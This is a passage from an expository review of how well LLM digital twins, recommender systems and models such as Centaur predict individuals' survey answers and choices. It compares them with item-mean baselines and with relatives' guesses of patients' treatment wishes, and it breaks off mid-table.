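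Researchers collected both Twin-2K-500 and the interviews specifically for this kind of study. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested whether they could build twins from existing data, as a company would have to do with its customer records. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households for 41 years and holds more than 900 answers per person from 2023 alone. They built twins of 500 participants in 60 ways and had the twins answer 183 questions withheld from the prompts.

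Kinzinger and Hartmann's best accuracy was 78.8 percent, and their best correlation across people was 0.59. The accuracy figure isn't directly comparable to Park and colleagues' 72.8 percent, because Kinzinger and Hartmann gave partial credit for near misses, while Park and colleagues counted only exact matches.

Their comparison of methods is useful to anyone building a twin:

- More answers in the prompt made the twins better, but with diminishing returns. The researchers added questions in order of how varied people's answers to them were, and the last quarter of the questions improved the results only a little.
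- With all the answers available, listing the original questions and answers gave higher accuracy than turning them into a written portrait of the person. This held for all three language models they tried.
- Letting the model reason before answering improved the correlation across people but not the accuracy.

The correlation of 0.59 is better evidence that these twins capture differences between people than the accuracy is. But it is the best result from 60 attempts, so a company that picked one method in advance should expect a somewhat lower correlation.

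## How much of a simulation's accuracy concerns the individual

A digital twin can predict a person's answer correctly because it captures something about that person or because most people would give the same answer. Its average accuracy over hundreds of questions doesn't separate the two. For example, someone who guesses that Maria locks her front door at night will almost certainly be right, but only because nearly everyone does. If he correctly guesses that she hates weddings, he probably knows something about her.

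In two large analyses of twins built from the Twin-2K-500 surveys, nearly all of the accuracy came from knowing how people in general answer. Park and colleagues' twins were clearly more accurate than that knowledge alone would make them, most likely because they were tested on a different kind of question and had closely related answers to draw on.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the materials were new, so a language model could not have learned the usual results from published papers.

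Each twin was GPT-4.1 given one participant's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The researchers compared these twins with random answers and with the same model given less information.

| Predictor | Average accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
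| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full twins scored 0.119 above random answers, and a model given no information about the individuals achieved 0.105 of that. Adding demographic facts contributed 0.012, and adding the hundreds of other answers contributed 0.002, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

The full record looks somewhat better when measured by correlation, which it raised from 0.145 to 0.197. But part of the correlation is unrelated to differences between individuals. Participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version, so even the model with no personal data has a correlation above zero.

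When people rated how little control they felt they had, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Twins with the full record could help an employer find the staff who feel least in control, but they would predict each person's ratings only slightly more accurately than twins without it.

### Twins that resemble the model more than the person

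Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which the twins distort human behavior. Two of them, ideological bias and hyper-rationality, concern the content of the twins' answers as a group. The other three affect how well a twin represents one person:

- **Insufficient individuation.** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin was on average 0.252 away from its own person, but only 0.175 away from the model with no personal data.
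- **Stereotyping.** The full twins were closer still to the demographic twins, at a distance of 0.132. Most of what the model did with 500 answers, it also did with 14 facts.
- **Representation bias.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

The distances make the twins look slightly worse than they are, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match. The first distortion may partly cause the third. If twins stay close to typical answers, they will make larger errors for people whose answers are unusual, and people with strong political or religious commitments may give unusual answers more often.

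### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn and colleagues measured how much twins know about individuals by dividing each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose people rate how much they like three things from 0 to 100, and Nora gives dogs 84, camping 25 and opera 56.

| | Dogs | Camping | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 70 | 50 | 30 |
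| Nora's general tendency | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Person-by-item signal | +5 | −25 | +20 |
| Noise | +4 | −5 | +1 |
| Nora's answer | 84 | 25 | 56 |

The item mean is the average answer of everyone who rated that item. Nora's deviation, her answer minus the item mean, is +14 for dogs, −25 for camping and +26 for opera. Part of each deviation is her general tendency to rate things a little higher than other people do, which is +5. The person-by-item signal is the rest of her stable opinion, such as her dislike of camping. The noise is the part that would change if she answered again next month.

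Predicting the mean answer to each question misses Nora's answers by 22 points on average, so it scores 78 out of 100 without using any information about her. A predictor that captures something about Nora in particular has to predict how her answers differ from those means.

Ahn and colleagues used 49 rating questions that Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice to separate the stable parts from the noise. They estimated each part's share of the variance in deviations, and how much of each stable part could be predicted from the twins' answers or from people's own earlier answers.

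| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the twin | Recovered by the person's earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% | 32% | 88% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 10% | 58% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

The two stable parts make up 61.2 percent of the variance, so most of what the twins miss is a lasting feature of the person rather than random variation in that person's answers. The person-by-item signal is by far the largest part, and the twins recover only a tenth of it.

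People's own earlier answers recover only 58 percent of this signal because they contain noise too. Nearly all of the noise (37.5 of the 38.8 points) is specific to single questions, so the signal's share of the question-specific variation in an earlier answer is

54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 37.5) = 59 percent

which is almost exactly what the earlier answers recover.

### The item mean as a competitor

Ahn and colleagues also compared language models with the item mean in four datasets. They calculated the mean from other participants' answers, so nobody's own answer affected their prediction. The last column below is the squared correlation between people's actual and predicted deviations.

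| Dataset | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study (133 rating questions) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 American election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate every time. In Twin-2K-500 its normalized accuracy was 92.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the twins.

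The comparison is not entirely fair to the twins, which had no access to other people's answers. The twins might also have done worse because their predictions were off on the average answer, even if they contained some information about the person. Ahn and colleagues tested directly for such information and found a little. They reassigned each mega-study participant's predictions to somebody else in the same study. In 10,000 reshuffles, the predictions never explained more than 0.04 percent of the variance, compared with 4.4 percent when paired correctly.

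### Missing information and unused information

The twins might do poorly because 500 survey answers don't contain the relevant facts, or because the language model can't use them well. To see how much relevant information the records contain, Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to them. Like the model of Facebook Likes, ridge regression penalizes large weights, but it penalizes their squares, which shrinks the weights without setting most of them to zero. For each question, they used some participants to estimate how records related to deviations, then predicted the deviations of participants left out of the fit.

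In Twin-2K-500, the regression explained 15.4 percent of the variance and the twins explained 5.3 percent. In the mega-study, the regression explained 9.0 percent and the twins 4.4 percent. So the records hold at least two or three times as much information as the twins use. The regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other people's answers to the same question, while the twins were given no such answers to show which parts of the record mattered.

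Still, 15.4 percent is only a quarter of the 61.2 percent that is stable. Peng and colleagues found similar limits with gradient-boosted trees, the method that Park and colleagues used on their survey data. Even after training on 650 people's answers to a question, the trees made predictions that correlated with other people's answers at less than 0.29. The twins' correlations were as high as those of trees trained on about 180 people, so anyone with a new question could use twins instead of surveying that many people. The twins' accuracy matched that of trees trained on about 75 people.

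How much of the person-by-item signal the twins recover depends heavily on the question. Ten of the 49 questions in Twin-2K-500 asked whether people supported particular policies. On these, the signal made up 55.7 percent of the variance in deviations, and the twins recovered 13.4 points of it. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, the signal was nearly as large, at 49.7 percent, but the twins recovered only 0.4 points. People's own earlier answers recovered 25.6 points on the same 29 questions, so much more of the signal could be predicted.

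The election survey shows a similar contrast. Predictions from GPT-3, a much older model, explained 21 percent of the variance in how liberal or conservative people said they were and 19 percent in party identification, but almost none in patriotism. Ahn and colleagues point out that such comparisons don't show whether the record lacks the relevant information or the model fails to use it.

### Richer records, newer models and training

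In the mega-study, adding personal data raised the share of variance in deviations that GPT-4.1 explained from 0.1 percent to 2.2 percent with demographics and 4.4 percent with the full record.

The relevance of the data seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma had twins predict people's answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and found that the parts of the record most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the full record. Correcting the twins' average error on each question largely removed the differences between twins' and people's average trait scores. It had little effect on the correlations across people, because it adds the same amount to everyone's prediction for a given question.

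Newer models haven't reliably captured more about individuals. With the full record and default settings, GPT-4.1 explained 3.1 percent of the variance in the mega-study, GPT-5 explained 2.2 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro explained 2.8 percent. Zhang and Ma tested six other models on Twin-2K-500, including DeepSeek V4-Flash. Most of the models' correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no higher than random answers could produce.

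Fine-tuning did the most to make twins' answers vary as much as people's, but the least to make each twin resemble its own person. When Peng and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread, so the twins differed from one another about as much as people do. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points, meaning those differences matched the actual people less well than before. In Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned model recovered only 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 without fine-tuning.

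Despite these failures, fine-tuning produced the most accurate predictor in Park and colleagues' results, probably because they trained the model on other people's answers to the same questions it had to predict. Ahn and colleagues' fourth dataset supports this explanation. A model that other researchers had trained on 170 social science experiments explained 7.6 percent of the variance in deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7 percent in 40 new ones. GPT-4o-mini without this training explained 1.8 percent in the new ones. Training apparently taught the model how people's characteristics related to their answers in particular experiments, and that knowledge didn't carry over to new ones.

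### Why the interview study got better results

Ahn and colleagues conclude that existing evidence does not establish that twins can stand in for specific people. They cite the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' paper, noting that it did not report an item-mean baseline. The revised version compares the twins with a similar baseline, the most common answer, and the best untrained twins are much more accurate.

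| | Interview study | Mega-study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Standard questions on attitudes and circumstances | New studies, often with unfamiliar scenarios |
| Personal data | A long interview and answers to other questions in the same survey | Over 500 answers from earlier surveys, more than half about personality |
| Language model | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-4.1 |
| Score | Exact matches | Distance from the answer |
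| Same prediction for everyone | 59.3 | 76.9 |
| Twin | 72.8 | 75.8 |

Any of the first four rows could explain why the twins won in one study and lost in the other. Some existing results help narrow down the explanations.

Whether a twin predicts better than a fixed answer can depend on how accuracy is scored. Suppose 30 people answer 2 on a five-point scale, 40 answer 3 and 30 answer 4. Predicting 3 for everyone is exactly right for 40 people and one point off for 60. A twin might be exactly right for 50 people, one point off for 30 and two points off for 20. The twin then has more exact matches than the fixed prediction, but its average error is larger, at 0.7 points compared with 0.6.

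That can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues scored personality by distance, and their combined twins were still clearly more accurate than the average answer. They also report a correlation of 0.64 for the combined twins on survey questions with ordered answers, before any adjustment for noise. They used a type of correlation that estimates the agreement between underlying opinions and tends to be higher than the ordinary kind, but this could hardly explain the difference between 0.64 and Peng and colleagues' 0.197.

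A model newer than GPT-4.1 isn't necessary to beat the modal answer, since Park and colleagues' combined twins also beat it with the older GPT-4o. Opus 5.5 might do better than GPT-4.1 on the mega-study, but neither Peng and colleagues nor Ahn and colleagues tested it.

Interviews aren't necessary either, since Park and colleagues' survey twins, which had no interview, were just as accurate as their interview twins. The survey twins were also more accurate than the mega-study's twins, perhaps because the answers in their prompts were more closely related to the questions. For example, they had to predict a person's view on one moral issue from her views on several others. She had given all of those answers, including the one being predicted, in the same session, but the comparison with her retest answers suggests that this explains only a small part of the twins' lead.

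**Differences in the questions** are the best-supported explanation. Park and colleagues' twins used the same model and personal data for economic games as for the survey, but in the games they predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did. In Twin-2K-500, the twins captured far more about people's support for policies than about their answers to most other questions.

Politics is not always easy to predict. In the mega-study, Peng and colleagues found lower correlations for political outcomes than for others. But one of their political studies, for example, asked what people thought of donors who give money to both parties. A person's record may show that she votes Republican but not how she would judge such donors.

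Results from statistical models that don't use a language model support both of the last two points. In Park and colleagues' survey, gradient-boosted trees closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and retest agreement, but they predicted individuals poorly in the mega-study. So the survey answers must have contained much more information about one another than the Twin-2K-500 records did about the new studies. It remains unclear how much of this difference is due to the questions and how much to the records, because no one has published a comparison in which the same model answers both sets of questions using the same people's interviews and survey records.

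### Could twins replace some of the participants?

Suppose researchers need 1,000 people for an experiment but can recruit only 900. If they have twins of other suitable people, they might use the twins' answers to make up for the missing 100. Wang and colleagues tested this in September 2026, using a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average of the twins' answers for people not surveyed + average difference between surveyed people's answers and their twins'

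The second term corrects for the twins' average error. If they rate everything 10 points too high, the correction subtracts 10. But it can't add information about individuals. If every twin gives the same answer, the twins of the missing people contribute nothing, because they would have given that answer whoever those people were.

The benefit therefore depends on the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. With a very large supply of twins and the best possible weighting, the reduction in the variance of the estimate is

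maximum reduction = correlation²

In an experiment, the correlation between twins' predictions and people's answers should be measured within each condition, because a twin must predict who answers higher or lower than others who saw the same version. To make up for the missing tenth of a sample, the squared correlation must exceed 0.1, which requires a correlation above 0.32.

Wang and colleagues calculated this correlation for 12 comparisons from the classic experiments in Twin-2K-500. The median was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. They then removed 10 percent of the human answers at random and checked whether the twins could restore the lost precision. The twins did not restore it in any of the 500 attempts for each comparison.

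The twins could reproduce an experiment's average result without predicting how individuals differed. In the framing experiment, which tests whether describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes people's choices, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations for people and 0.94 for the twins, but the correlation within conditions was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, the twins' average effect was in the wrong direction.

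A second test gave the models a better chance, because it concerned how Democrats and Republicans see each other, and the models were given each person's party. GPT-5.4's predictions of the group differences were off by about half as much as GPT-4.1 mini's. But its predictions correlated with individuals' answers at only 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1 mini. Even the best model could reduce the variance by no more than 6.9 percent.

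Twins might still produce savings on questions they answer better than the ones in these tests. Park and colleagues' interview twins predicted personality scores with a correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they could reduce the variance of an estimated average score by up to 31 percent. But each twin would need a two-hour interview, while the questionnaire that the twin would replace has 44 items. The saving would be worthwhile only if researchers could reuse the interviews in many other studies.

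## Predicting individual choices and tastes

Unlike digital twins, which rely mainly on what people say about themselves, recommender systems and models of choice learn from people's past choices and ratings. They don't require people to give interviews or explain their reasons.

Algorithms have been more accurate than friends and family at guessing which jokes someone will like, and more accurate than psychological theories at predicting choices in experiments. But many of these algorithms predict only what share of people will choose an option, and none of the main studies asked people to forecast their own choices.

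### How collaborative filtering works

Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will think of something from other people's ratings, giving the most weight to people whose ratings are most like hers. It assumes that two users who rate some items similarly will also rate other items similarly, according to *Eigentaste*, a technical report from the University of California, Berkeley.

Suppose Lena and three other people rate jokes from 1 to 10, and Lena has not yet read the fifth one.

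| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Average of these four | Joke 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | ? |
| Omar | 9 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Priya | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Quinn | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

A simple version of the method has four steps:

1. Subtract each person's average from their rating of joke 5, so that generous and harsh raters become comparable. Omar's 9 becomes +3, while Priya's 3 and Quinn's 3 become −2.
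2. Correlate each person's first four ratings with Lena's. The results are 0.96 for Omar, −0.99 for Priya and 0 for Quinn.
3. Average the numbers from step 1, using the correlations as weights.
4. Add Lena's own average.

The prediction for Lena is therefore

5 + (0.96 × 3 + (−0.99) × (−2) + 0 × (−2)) ÷ (0.96 + 0.99 + 0) = 7.5

Priya's dislike of joke 5 raises Lena's predicted rating, because the two have opposite tastes. The joke's average rating and Lena's average rating are both 5, so the other 2.5 points of the prediction come from the pattern of Lena's likes and dislikes. They estimate the person-by-item signal, which the digital twins mostly missed.

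Four jokes are far too few for a reliable correlation, and real systems use many more ratings. They still have no basis for predicting Lena's ratings until she has rated something, and little basis if nobody's tastes are related to hers. They also can't predict the noise in her ratings.

### Guessing what a friend will find funny

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared how well a recommender system and people predicted which jokes someone would find funny. The researchers chose jokes because people should have many advantages over a computer at this task.

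In one study, pairs of people visiting a Chicago museum together sat at separate computers and rated the same 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings, picked at random, and predicted the other eight. The columnist Cass Sunstein, writing in the Valley News (2016) about an early version of the research, reported 61 pairs, most of them friends or relatives. A later account, *It's No Joke*, gives 75 pairs, including spouses and close friends.

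The recommender also worked from four of a person's ratings. The researchers had modeled how people's ratings of any four jokes relate to their ratings of the rest, using data from 454 people. The simplest model of this kind would be

predicted rating = baseline for the joke + weighted sum of the four known ratings

People predicted their partners' ratings fairly well, but the recommender was clearly more accurate. Sunstein reports that the recommender also won several other contests, which involved thousands of people. The published paper concludes that recommenders outperform strangers, friends and family.

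This is better evidence than the Facebook comparison with spouses, because the human judges were predicting their own companions' ratings. But the recommender had hundreds of people's ratings of each joke, while a husband at the museum had only his own reaction and four of his wife's ratings. If he loves a joke that nearly everybody else finds feeble, he may predict that she will like it too, while the recommender will start from the joke's low average. Some of the recommender's advantage may therefore come from information about the jokes rather than about the person. A fairer contest would show the husband each joke's average rating before he guesses. It would also be useful to test how well the average rating predicts by itself, since item averages beat several language models in the twin studies.

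The result concerns individuals, but it doesn't compare the algorithm with the person whose taste was being predicted. Her own ratings were the standard for accuracy, so she could have done worse than the algorithm only by rating the same jokes differently a second time.

Yeomans and colleagues also found that people were reluctant to rely on the recommender, even though it was more accurate. Its accuracy was measured against people's own ratings, so those who preferred a human's advice would tend to get jokes they found less funny.

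### Predicting how many people take a gamble

Psychologists who study risky choice ask people to choose between options such as a certain $40 and an even chance of $100. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues ran the largest such experiment up to that time and used machine learning to find theories that fit the results (*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, 2021).

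A standard theory says that people choose the gamble with the highest value, where

value = sum of (probability of each outcome × its utility)

"Utility" is how much the outcome matters to the person. Theorists have traditionally assumed a formula for it, such as the square root of the amount of money. Peterson and colleagues instead wrote decision theories in a form that let a neural network learn such parts from the data, by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the prediction error. Researchers can understand a network that has learned only a utility curve by plotting the curve, while an unrestricted network might predict just as well but would be hard to interpret as a theory.

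Plonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, combined theory and machine learning differently. They took the predictions of a finished theory and gave them to a learning algorithm as one of its inputs. Their preferred theory was BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which assumes that people combine an estimate of a gamble's average payoff with a small mental sample of its possible outcomes. The researchers compared BEAST with older theories, including cumulative prospect theory, on 48 gambling problems that they had kept out of training. They concluded that when data are limited, it is best to start from a theory that already describes behavior well. (BEAST had been fitted to some extra kinds of problem as well as the 182 used for its rivals, so the comparison was not quite even.)

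*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) extended the approach to gambles described in words. It tested several ways of combining BEAST with language models, including first training the language models on 20,000 artificial numerical problems labeled with BEAST's predictions.

Much of this success is in predicting the share of people who choose an option. Plonsky and colleagues measure accuracy by the "equivalent number of observations", the number of people one would have to watch for their average choice to predict as well as the model does. With BEAST as its only input from theory, the algorithm scored 16.75, so it predicts a gamble's popularity about as well as the average choice of 17 people does.

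That is a real saving for a researcher, but it does little to predict any one person's choice. If a model predicts that 60 percent of people will take a gamble, and exactly 60 percent do, that figure is still only a base rate for any individual. The model gives a cautious retiree and a professional poker player the same forecast. It is still impressive, because it can predict the base rate for a gamble nobody has yet seen.

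The same limit applies to models that predict choices from a description of a game, without any information about the players. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, analyzed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and their neural network predicted choices more accurately than the leading theories of strategic behavior. Like the gambling studies, this one compared the model with theories, not with people's predictions of their own choices.

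### Centaur

The Centaur model does use information about the individual. Binz, Akata and colleagues described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset they compiled from 160 psychological experiments in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices.

Each record in Psych-101 is a written account of one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, her choices and their outcomes. The researchers trained Centaur only on the participants' responses, so that it would learn to predict behavior rather than write instructions. Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice from the instructions and her first 49 choices with their outcomes, so two people in the same experiment can get different predictions. But the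 model gets no information about either of them from outside the session, such as age or personality. Binz and colleagues call this a gap in the data that they want to fill.

The main test used the 10 percent of participants in each experiment whose data the researchers had left out of training. They scored the predictions by

negative log-likelihood = −average of log(probability given to the choice the person made)

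Lower scores are better. A model that always gives even odds on two options scores 0.69, and one that is certain and right every time scores 0. The researchers also tested Centaur on experiments outside Psych-101. One gave a familiar task a new story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, one added a third option to a two-option task, and one used logic questions based on the American law school entrance exam.

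| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

The cognitive models in the last column are psychologists' formulas for particular kinds of task. Centaur beat them in every experiment but one. In the first row, its score corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the choices people actually made, compared with 57 percent for the cognitive models.

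The lower rows are harder to interpret. With three options, equal odds would score 1.10, so the cognitive model's 0.98 was barely better than guessing. The researchers had fitted that model to the two-option task, and Centaur's large lead mainly shows how badly the cognitive model transferred. If participants had five answers to choose from on the logic questions, as in the real exam, equal odds would score 1.61, and Centaur did slightly worse than that, although it improved on Llama.

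### An average person as the opponent

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this kind of comparison puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to some of a person's choices and test it on the rest. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for everybody.

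A common model of learning shows why this matters. After each choice, it updates the value of the chosen option:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose two participants value an option at 0.8, choose it and get no reward. The fast learner, with a learning rate of 0.9, lowers the value to 0.08 and will probably switch. The slow learner, with a rate of 0.1, lowers it only to 0.72 and will probably stay. A model that uses a rate of 0.5 for both puts the value at 0.40, which is wrong for each of them. Centaur can instead use a participant's earlier choices to infer whether she tends to switch after a loss.

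So some of Centaur's lead may come from adapting to the person, which the models it was compared with could not do. That would be good evidence that a person's record helps to predict her choices, but it wouldn't show that a language model uses the record better than a simple formula fitted to her.

In one analysis, Binz and colleagues fitted cognitive models to each participant. People chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts of differing reliability. The models were compared using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The first model, based on a language model's suggestion, assumed that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. It scored 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

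The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the first model didn't. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the approval of a more reliable expert. A revised model allowed for differences in how people weigh the number of positive ratings against the experts' reliability. It scored 71.7 with two adjustable numbers per person, doing as well as Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model. This was one task with fewer than 100 participants, but it suggests that comparing Centaur with models of the average person made its lead look larger than it would be against well-chosen models of each individual.

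### What Centaur might be picking up

Several critics argue that Centaur predicts choices without having learned much about how people think. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu attribute much of its advantage to patterns in a person's successive choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions, and also when they replaced the instructions with an order always to press J. When they deleted everything except the participant's sequence of keypresses, Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on two tasks. Its predictions were significantly better with the original text, so it did use the rest of the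 information, though it could evidently do a lot without it.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The misleading instruction to always press J is weak evidence for this, because the text after it showed that the participant hadn't always done so. A good predictor should infer that someone who has been ignoring a rule will probably keep ignoring it. The results with keypresses alone are more informative. A predictor may legitimately use a person's habits of repeating and alternating, but these habits reveal very little about what she wants.

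Namazova and colleagues explain how well a rule can predict people's choices just by repeating their previous ones. For example, a woman might play 100 rounds of a game with two slot machines, in which the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. If she plays the initially better machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays the other from then on, the rule "she will do what she did last time" correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices. It misses only her switch, the one choice that shows she has learned something.

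To test Centaur for the same weakness, researchers ran it with its own previous choices as input instead of a person's.

- In the slot-machine game, Centaur adapted only weakly after the change, and in some runs it never switched at all. Plain Llama behaved more like a typical learner, although it had predicted choices less well. (The choices to be predicted here came from a simulated learner, not from people.)
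- In a task where people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find, Centaur did not show this difference.
- In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made far more errors than people. A model designed for the test beat it both at predicting people's choices and at producing humanlike ones.

Binz and colleagues had reported better results for the exploration task. In their results, Centaur earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 points, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Similar totals can come from different patterns over the rounds, which may explain part of the disagreement, but the two groups of researchers also disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

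Other objections concern Centaur as a theory of the mind. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behavior successfully does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could model almost any data with statistical regularities, whether or not the data came from a mind. Even if both arguments are right, Centaur could still predict very well what somebody will press next.

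Live Science asked Binz and colleagues about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but they did not reply before it was published. Some researchers have defended Centaur's simulated behavior, though. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data from models like it as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior". In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from the choices of 25 participants per experiment, all simulated by Centaur. The researchers then tested these theories on ten experiments with real people. But the theories predicted how often people would choose each option, so this was again a test of averages, which Centaur could pass without being able to predict any particular participant's choices.

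### How the person could compete

In all these studies, participants give answers but are never asked to predict them beforehand. For many experimental tasks, it is hard to see how they could. Asking people which of two gambles they would take is nearly the same as having them choose. They can't say how funny they will find a joke until they have read it, and by then they have already reacted.

A fair comparison therefore requires people and the algorithm to forecast a choice some time before it is made. Before the slot-machine game, for example, a researcher could ask people how many losses in a row would make them switch. A model could predict the same number from their choices in an earlier session, and the researcher could then check which forecast was closer to what they did in the game. The researcher should also test the base rate, by assuming that everyone switches after the average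 number of losses, because this might be more accurate than both forecasts.

The two 2026 studies described at the start, *Should I State or Should I Show?* on lotteries and *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, come closer to such a contest. But both compare a person's choices with her general description of her preferences, which is a weaker predictor than her forecast of a particular choice. For example, someone who writes "I avoid risk" may still know that she would bet two dollars on a horse.

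## Predicting the medical treatment a patient would want

A patient in a coma can't predict her own choices or tell her doctors whether to restart her heart if it stops, so somebody else has to work out what she would have wanted. Between a quarter and a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make key medical decisions, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026).

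When a patient cannot make a treatment decision, a relative usually predicts what the patient would want. Bioethicists have proposed that an algorithm assist or even replace the relative, so the algorithm is compared with the relative rather than the patient. A crude rule based on what most people want has matched relatives' accuracy, and the first machine-learning models have been more accurate than patients' partners. The most ambitious proposal, a language model trained on the patient's own writing, has not been tested.

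### How well relatives guess

People can write an advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. Most don't, and the directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Most American states then ask a surrogate for a substituted judgment, the decision the patient would have made. Under this standard, a daughter who would want dialysis for her mother should refuse it if she thinks her mother would have refused.

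Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a surrogate has predicted her wishes correctly, so they describe hypothetical situations to people who can still decide. They ask these people which treatments they would want, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, people imagine that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke and are unlikely to recover, and say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped.

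*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a systematic review of 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment preferences. The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have appointed, and several studies found physicians less accurate than either.

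Surprisingly, the review also found that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help, though some individual studies found that it did. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with 29 percent higher accuracy, and a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values. Agreement ranged from 33 to 100 percent across the studies it lists, so it evidently depends a great deal on the questions and the people.

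### A rule that knows nothing about the patient

Sixty-eight percent means little without a baseline. Shalowitz and colleagues supplied one by writing a rule from opinion surveys of the American public:

- If treatment offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, predict that the patient wants it.
- If the chance of permanently losing those abilities is above 99 percent, predict that she doesn't.

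They applied the rule to the life-saving scenarios from the review for which they had enough data. It was right 78.5 percent of the time, and surrogates were right 78.4 percent of the time in the same scenarios. (Both figures exceed 68 percent, probably because these scenarios were easier.)

The rule gives every patient in a scenario the same prediction, so its accuracy there is the share of patients who gave that answer. Predicting the most common answer to each scenario would therefore have been at least as accurate as the rule, and so at least as accurate as the relatives, whose knowledge of the individual patient gave them no overall advantage.

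One likely reason is that surrogates often project their own wishes onto the patient. However, many scenarios gave no numerical odds, so Shalowitz and colleagues used some discretion in the comparison, applying the rule according to whether the description sounded hopeful or bleak.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) allows a similar comparison. Its sample was 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over whose partners had completed the same questionnaire. Each person answered questions about three medical decisions and guessed their partner's answers.

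| Question | Most common answer | Errors if everyone gets that answer | Partners' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo life-prolonging measures if unlikely to regain capacity | Yes, 94.6% | 5.4% | 8.4% |
| Resuscitation in current health | Yes, 63.3% | 36.7% | 27.3% |
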